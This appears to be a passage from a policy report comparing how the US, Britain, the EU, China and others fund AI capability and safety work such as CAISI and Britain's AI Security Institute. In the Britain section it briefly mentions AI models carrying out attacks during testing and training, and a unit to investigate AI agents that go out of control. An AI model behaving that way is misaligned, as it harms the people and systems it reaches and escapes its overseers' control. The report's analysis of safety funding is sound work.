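| AI Agent Accountability Act | Murphy | Hawley |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | – |

The last bill would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a safety agency, and neither of its lead sponsors is a Republican. Sponsorship is much weaker evidence of agreement than a vote. Crowell & Moring counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the original FRONTIER Act, in a House of 435 members. Two Democrats and a Republican lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members.

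The White House prefers what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing", and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. AI developers are split, as seen most clearly in where their money went in the elections.

### The arithmetic of a filibuster and a veto

Democrats won far more seats than forecasters expected. Republicans held the Senate 53–47 before the vote, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues put the Democrats ahead 56–44 in the new Senate and 259–173 or better in the new House, with three House seats unsettled.

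The next table assumes that everyone votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Finding the four Republican senators needed for 60 votes may not be hard. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter AI rules, thinks 60 votes are probably possible and names three Republicans who have pushed for action: Blackburn, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy. Those three and a united Democratic side would make 59. He expects narrower measures to do better, such as requiring developers to protect their models from theft by foreign governments.

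The veto is a much higher barrier, because 11 Senate Republicans, a quarter of the total, would have to vote against their own president. They might not, even if the bill had passed by a large majority. In January 2026 the House tried to override Trump's veto of a bill for a Colorado water pipeline, which both chambers had passed without recorded opposition. The vote was 248 to 177, short of the two-thirds needed, because most Republicans sided with Trump. About 35 Republicans voted to override, and the same number would be enough in the new House.

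Supporters can avoid confronting the president directly by adding a provision to a bill he can't easily refuse. Wiblin suggests proper funding for CAISI as the obvious provision to add. If Democrats put the $84 million budget the Institute for Progress proposed for the centre into the science spending bill, it would be about 0.1% of the $81.1 billion in the Senate's draft. To block it, Trump would also have to refuse the budgets of the FBI and NASA, which seems very unlikely. The annual defence policy bill is less useful because it authorises spending without providing the money.

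Binding rules are harder to pass this way because the president cares more about them. Trump has refused such bills before. In December 2018 he would not accept a stopgap funding bill without money for a border wall, and parts of the government closed for 35 days. Two years later he vetoed the defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits, but both chambers overrode him. The leaders of both parties in the House already support adding limits on exports of advanced chips to this year's defence bill, although those limits would bind chip makers more than AI developers.

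Committees can also hold hearings and demand documents without the president's consent. Wiblin wants them to ask developers which models they are training and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work from them. Hearings could reveal a good deal about what the companies know, but they would not give CAISI more staff to check it.

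### What voters want, and what they would pay

Polls show wide public support for AI rules. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows, but he does not name the poll. His figure matches a Gallup survey from spring 2025, in which people chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed progress, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Most polling since then has been about data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes a national poll from August 2026 and was written by the researchers who ran it. NBC News asked voters about AI and data centres in its November exit poll.

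| Poll | Who answered | Finding | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | More than 3,000 adults | 80% would keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| August 2026 survey | 1,000 adults | 65% oppose a data centre in their community | 76% | 52% |
| NBC exit poll | Midterm voters | 76% oppose a new data centre in their community | – | – |
| NBC exit poll | Midterm voters | Two thirds think AI will do society more harm than good | – | – |

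CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found large majorities against local data centres in its own exit poll. Gallup's figure is the most useful in the table for judging safety policy because its question included a trade-off. It is also the oldest, and public concern has probably grown since the 2026 cyberattacks.

In the NBC poll, 23% of voters called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin say the question was about data centres, while Lau and colleagues say it was about AI and data centres. Either way, a voter who feared higher electricity bills could have given the same answer as one who feared losing control of AI. In the August survey, 28% of respondents raised environmental harm in their own words, and 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

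Local ballots have the same limitation. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures that Talking Points Memo counts as restricting data centres, but one of those, in Kansas, banned a type of battery storage. The paper also finds that people who opposed data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after accounting for party and ideology. That doesn't prove the issue changed many votes. In an AP poll reported by Scripps, voters' main concerns included the cost of living and government corruption.

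Support for rules doesn't show support for public spending on safety. Voters may expect companies to pay the cost of a rule, whereas a testing centre needs taxes or cuts elsewhere. None of these polls asked people whether they would accept higher taxes or cuts. The trade-off in Gallup's question was slower AI development, which many people who think AI is harmful would count as a benefit. Americans have also told pollsters for decades that the government spends too much in total, while favouring more money for most individual programmes.

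Public support would probably depend on the size of the budget. The Institute for Progress's plan for CAISI would cost about 25 cents per person a year, and few voters would notice it. Spending 1% of GDP on safety, as the economist Charles Jones recommends, would cost more than $900 per person, and nothing in these polls suggests that most people would agree to that. For the smaller sum, a better poll question would be whether to take $50 million from grants to local police and give it to CAISI.

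### Money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI rules in 2026. Public First wants stricter ones. Its donors include Anthropic and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

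| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |

Together the networks spent nearly twelve times what Congress gave CAISI for the year. Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) examined the election filings for The Intercept shortly before the vote. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. They spent $21.3 million in the primaries on one losing candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law.

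That victory also cost Leading the Future donations. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected strongly after the Bores race, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Some of the politicians the group helped did not adopt its views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules.

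Individual donors spent much more. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republican campaigns. These donors had many aims besides AI policy, so their totals don't measure spending against AI rules.

Money is probably more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. Opponents of a bill need 41 senators to keep debate going, or 34 to uphold a veto, while its supporters need a majority in both chambers and usually the president. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash in late October, which it could use to warn a few undecided senators about their next election. After this year's election results, however, some of those senators may fear voters more than the group's spending.

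### Which agreements would survive a change of power

The agreement on testing has already survived one change of president. Both parties now say CAISI needs more money, and the administration has requested it. CAISI will probably therefore survive under a Democratic Congress and whoever becomes president in 2029. Its independence is less secure, because Congress and the White House have not agreed that it should publish its results.

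For capability, agreement on shared computing looks durable because NAIRR has outlasted a change of president and has bipartisan support. The $46 billion plan for government-owned infrastructure lacks bipartisan support. If Republicans don't pass it before January, it will have to compete with other defence programmes in the yearly spending bills, where Democrats will have a say.

The president rejects the binding federal rules that many in Congress want, so there is no agreement on them to preserve. His voluntary arrangements are fragile because the next president could drop them on the first day in office. Congress largely agrees that states should stay free to regulate until federal rules exist, and the elections strengthened that position. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and no bill to block state laws can now pass Congress without Democratic votes.

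A federal statute would last longer than any of these arrangements, because repealing it would normally take 60 senators and a willing president. The same requirements make it hard to pass one before 2029. Wiblin thinks only another incident at least as shocking as the cyberattack on Hugging Face would change Trump's mind or produce a majority that could override him.

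## How other governments fund AI development and safety

A British chancellor can raise a testing centre's funding in a single budget, which CAISI's supporters in Congress haven't managed to do since 2024. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, gave Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) another £120 million, twice its planned budget for the year, without needing votes from other parties. But the same control over spending also let the Labour government cancel a national supercomputer four weeks after taking office in 2024.

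| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block new money | Either chamber, 41 senators or the president | In practice, the prime minister and the finance ministry | For the seven-year budget, any of 27 governments or the European Parliament | Party leaders, though local governments can run out of money |
| Usual length of a commitment | One year | Three to four years | Seven years | Five-year plans, and investment funds that last longer |
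| Effect of the last change of government | CAISI survived under a new name, and Congress refused deep science cuts | AISI survived, but ministers cancelled the supercomputer and then revived it | No single change, because national governments change at different times | No change of leader since 2012 |
| Safety share | CAISI gets 1.5% of NSF and NIST money for AI | AISI gets 12% of the money for the government's AI plan | Unknown | Unknown |

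### Britain's AI Security Institute

Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak founded the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a statement from that month in which ministers said their plans for growth through AI depended on dealing with its risks. The finance ministry's June 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

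The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) lists £66 million for AISI in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which is meant to maintain existing operations. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million will buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27. DSIT also describes its figures as a guide and says it may take money from programmes that underperform. Even so, AISI can plan several years ahead, while CAISI still doesn't know its budget for the financial year that began in October.

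By March 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026). Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. It also found that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. This suggests that AISI's larger budget leads to better testing, although developers choose which findings to publish.

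AISI's legal position is about as weak as CAISI's. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law that would make the institute more independent of ministers, but in July 2026 it was still part of DSIT. It has no power to regulate. In an April 2026 answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, described AISI's role as building evidence to inform the government.

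Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT almost at once. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported on 21 July that AI policy would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI would join a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. The Institute for Government, a think tank, noted that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up.

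The reorganisation doesn't seem to have cost AISI any money, but Parliament has found it harder to follow what is happening. Two weeks after the announcement, the Commons science committee still didn't know where DSIT's civil servants would go (Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*). Another committee asked in July to meet AISI, waited almost two months for a proposed date, and was then offered one when its members were away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, its chairman, Byrne (2026), complained to AISI's director that this was no way for a public institution to treat Parliament. A brief scheduling dispute is much less serious than the halt to CAISI's publications, but British MPs have little power over AISI's budget, so they can't easily use it to demand answers.

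### How much of Britain's money pays for safety

AISI's £240 million comes from a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Most of the rest pays for capability, including more computing power for researchers and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that invests in British companies. UKRI, the main public research funder, has another £1.6 billion for AI from 2026 to 2030. AISI's funding is 12% of the settlement, but about 5.5% of the total when UKRI's £1.6 billion and £750 million for the supercomputer are included. The share spent on safety research could be higher, because some UKRI grants also pay for it and some of these sums may overlap.

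Capability spending is also growing by larger amounts than safety spending. DSIT raised one unit's budget by £150.3 million for 2026/27, mainly for research computing and the Sovereign AI Unit. That increase was two and a half times AISI's annual budget.

Healey's October budget shifted AI funding towards safety. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, puts the AI package at over £700 million and counts at least £415 million of it as security spending. Much of the security money pays for using AI against other threats. For example, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and a £60 million programme that will use it to defend computer networks. The clearest funding for safety research is AISI's £120 million, about 17% of the package. Professional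 Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control.

The biosecurity laboratory will depend heavily on AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is contributing. As with NAIRR, the companies could later withdraw that support.

The increase came after a series of security incidents. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, mentions attacks by AI models during testing and training. It also reports that organisations around the world took websites offline on 22 October, after AI models found serious flaws in the programming language PHP. The government announced the £120 million two days later. The Treasury must have prepared the package earlier, but a large increase after months of alarming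 news fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of how budgets change.

### Six times or eight times CAISI's budget

DSIT's figures help reconcile Transformer's ratio of almost six with the Associated Press's ratio of about eight. The answer depends on the year chosen for AISI and on whether CAISI's federal loan counts. At about $1.33 to the pound, the possible ratios are:

| AISI budget | In dollars | Compared with CAISI's $10 million appropriation | Compared with $15 million, including the loan |
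|---|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025/26) | $88 million | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (2026/27) | $80 million | 8.0 times | 5.3 times |

Transformer probably compared AISI's 2025/26 budget with CAISI's total including the loan, and the Associated Press probably compared AISI's 2026/27 budget with CAISI's appropriation alone. The figure of 5.3 times is the fairest comparison of what the two centres can spend in 2026.

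The gap may soon widen. If AISI spends the extra £120 million evenly over the three years from April 2027, it will have £100 million a year, or about $133 million. That would be almost five times the $27 million the administration has requested for CAISI, and 13 times CAISI's budget if Congress leaves it at $10 million.

### The Edinburgh supercomputer

AISI is cheap enough for most governments to keep, but the supercomputer planned for the University of Edinburgh would cost about 13 times AISI's yearly budget. That makes the supercomputer a harder test of whether a strong executive makes funding steadier. Sunak's government announced the project in October 2023, and the university expected the machine to be 50 times faster than any existing British one, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Edinburgh University supercomputer to get £750m* (2025).

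Labour cancelled the £800 million Edinburgh supercomputer project at the start of August 2024, along with a related £500 million fund. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine (Times Higher Education, *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’*, 2024). Ten months later, ministers reversed the decision and promised up to £750 million (UK government, *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*). They promised another £1 billion for AI computing the same week.

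The parties disagree about whether the original money existed. DSIT said the previous government had promised the £800 million but never put it in the department's budget, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* (2025). If that is right, the university relied on an announcement that, like an American authorisation, provided no money. Alan Mak, a Conservative spokesman, told the Commons that the project ministers had dropped was "fully funded" (The Stack's *Labour does a Scottish supercomputer U-turn*).

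British ministers could cancel their project almost overnight and revive it within a year, without having to win a separate vote either time. The Superconducting Super Collider was much harder to cancel, but nobody could revive it. Britain's strong executive made funding faster to withdraw and restore, but the cancellation still left a university with an empty building.

### The European Union's seven-year budget

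The European Union decides its spending more slowly and for longer periods. Every seven years, the 27 national governments must agree unanimously on limits for each broad category of spending, and the European Parliament must consent. The current limits run from 2021 to 2027 and total about €1.2 trillion. The governments and the Parliament pass a budget within these limits each year, but they mostly argue over small changes.

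Existing EU spending is well protected. If member governments can't agree on a new seven-year budget framework in time, the spending limits from the old framework's final year continue automatically, though many individual programmes would need new laws. If they fail to pass a yearly budget, the EU can still spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, had €95.5 billion for seven years. In 2024 the governments took €2.1 billion of it, about 2%, to help pay for other priorities, including aid to Ukraine. The US Congress cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 8% the same year.

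The disadvantage is that governments chose the current limits in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission says it puts about €1 billion a year into AI through Horizon Europe and a programme for digital technology. Paying for anything on the scale of a frontier data centre has required a new law, contributions from national governments and a great deal of private money.

### AI gigafactories

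In February 2025 the European Commission proposed very large computing centres called AI gigafactories. Each would have around 100,000 AI chips, according to Euronews (2025), and start-ups could use the centres to develop models. The Commission planned four or five centres costing €20 billion in total, with about 70% of the money from private investors. An informal call for ideas attracted 77 proposals from 16 countries (European Commission's *AI gigafactories*).

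EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its members buy supercomputers, had no legal authority to fund gigafactories. The Commission proposed amending the law in July 2025, according to EUbusiness, and national governments adopted the amendment in January 2026. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) announced the formal competition on 30 July 2026. By then, the plan had grown to seven centres and €30 billion.

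The competition has two classes of project. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that up to four smaller projects could each receive €100 million from the EU in a first phase and another €400 million in a second. Up to three larger ones could receive twice as much. If all seven went ahead, the EU's contribution would be:

first phase = 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion

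second phase = 4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion

| Source of money | Amount (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| EU, first phase | Up to 1 |
| EU, second phase | Up to 4 |
| National governments | Up to 5 |
| Private investors | At least 20 |

Only about €1 billion of the total is committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), which matches the first phase. The second phase would probably depend on the next seven-year budget, which starts in 2028. National governments may also struggle to find their share. France plans to contribute €100 million (Le Monde Informatique, *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*), and if all 18 countries that have signed the purchasing agreement did the same, they would raise €1.8 billion of the €5 billion.

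EuroHPC and those 18 countries will spend their money on computing time at the new centres, which researchers and start-ups can then use. Having a guaranteed customer makes it easier for the builders to raise private money, but they still need investors who believe European companies will buy the rest of the time. Bids were due by 12 November 2026. EuroHPC expects to choose the winners by early 2027, two years after the Commission announced the plan, and the centres should open within 18 months of the contracts being signed.

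### The AI Office

Europe's main AI safety institution, the AI Office, is a regulator. The European Commission created it in 2024, partly to enforce the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum fine could be about $1 billion, based on its revenue for the first half of 2026.

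These powers let the AI Office demand access to models, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. Its resources are modest. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff in 2024, but these include lawyers, economists and administrators, and some work on promoting European AI, so few can be specialists in testing frontier models. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing models for dangerous abilities. The office's legal position is very secure, because changing the AI Act takes a majority of the Parliament and a large majority of national governments. A future Commission could still weaken enforcement by moving staff to other work.

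### China

China's cabinet draws up the central budget each year, and the legislature, the National People's Congress, has never rejected one. Communist Party leaders set priorities in five-year plans, the latest for 2026 to 2030. But much of the money for AI comes from outside the annual central budget.

China funds AI partly through state investment funds, which buy shares in companies to sell later at a profit. A national AI fund began in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), partly from a larger state fund for the chip industry. Local governments also offer support. For example, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in 2025 to help companies pay for computing power, and some provinces have cut the electricity bills of data centres that use Chinese chips. Public money also supports research institutes that train their own models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory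 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

Estimates of Chinese government spending on AI depend heavily on what researchers count. Martin Beraja and three other economists estimated that government funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or nearly $8 billion a year. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that Chinese governments would spend about $56 billion on AI buildings and equipment that year. Both figures could be right because they measure different kinds of spending.

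Announcements also overlap. Suppose a national fund puts 1 billion yuan into a provincial fund, which adds 1 billion of its own and invests the whole 2 billion in a developer. If both funds and the developer announce their sums, the announcements add up to 5 billion yuan, although the developer received only 2 billion. Some announced funds never raise their full target. State-owned telephone companies also build data centres, which may or may not count as public spending.

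Far less is known about China's funding for AI safety. In early 2025 several universities and state institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes but has no known budget of its own. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for dangerous abilities and published a framework for managing severe risks in 2025, but it pays for this work from the same funds as its capability research. Chinese regulators also require companies to assess public chatbots before launch, mostly at the companies' expense. Those assessments cover discrimination and privacy but focus particularly on political content that the state forbids, so their cost would be a poor measure of spending on safety research.

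Chinese funding can be unreliable even without formal opposition. Local governments depend on selling land, and that income has fallen sharply since 2021. A chip factory in Wuhan with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan collapsed in 2021 despite local officials' support. Xi Jinping has led the country since 2012, so nobody knows how a change of leader would affect spending on AI.

### Smaller funders and shared funds

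Some smaller countries publish clearer figures. Canada promised C$2.4 billion for AI in its 2024 budget, including C$2 billion for computing power and C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, about 2% of the total. The Liberal Party has stayed in power since then, so no other party has yet had to decide whether to keep the promise. South Korea changed presidents in June 2025, and the new government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) on AI in 2026, roughly three times the previous year's sum. Most of it was for computing power, industry and public services.

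Governments can also share the cost of safety research. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It began with £15 million from partners that included Canada's safety institute, UKRI, Anthropic and Amazon. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the fund had reached £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects across eight countries. AISI also has its own £5 million fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000 (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*).

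Having several funders makes a programme less vulnerable to any one government, and the genome project benefited from having two agencies behind it. The Alignment Project is weaker because it depends on developers, who might lose interest in research that criticised their products. International promises can also lapse. In November 2024 a group of governments and a charity promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The American share was to come from the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

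### What separated powers change

Britain and the United States mostly fit Tsebelis's theory of veto players, which predicts that policy is harder to change when more actors can block it. British ministers could double AISI's budget and cancel a supercomputer with little resistance. In the United States, supporters of CAISI have struggled to raise its budget, but the administration also failed in its attempt to cut NSF's budget by more than half. A new programme would generally be easier to start in Britain, while an established one would be safer in the United States if its supporters in Congress kept backing it.

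The EU commits money for seven years at a time, even though it has more veto players than the United States. The main difference is that when nobody agrees on a new budget, the EU's existing spending limits continue automatically, while American agencies close unless Congress passes another law. Congress could copy part of the EU's approach without giving up any power by appropriating several years of money for CAISI at once, as it did for chip factories in 2022.

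South Korea also doesn't fit neatly into a simple contrast between presidential and parliamentary systems. It elects its president and legislature separately, but the legislature can't increase any budget item without the government's consent. The new president's party also held a majority of the seats in 2025. Those two facts probably explain the rapid growth in AI spending better than having a president does.

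Four large systems and two smaller ones are too few to separate the effect of institutions from other causes. AISI may have more money than CAISI because British ministers control the budget, or because Sunak took a personal interest in AI and hosted the first international summit on its safety. Britain also has fewer large developers to lobby against strict testing. In 2024, the same ministers, working under the same rules, kept AISI but cancelled the supercomputer. The most likely reason is cost, since closing AISI would have saved very little, while the two computing cancellations removed £1.3 billion of promised spending.

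AISI hasn't yet been through a change of government while its budget was large. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, about seven months before AISI's present funding plan ends. If the institute is spending £100 million a year by then, a new chancellor looking for savings will have more reason to cut it than Labour had in 2024.
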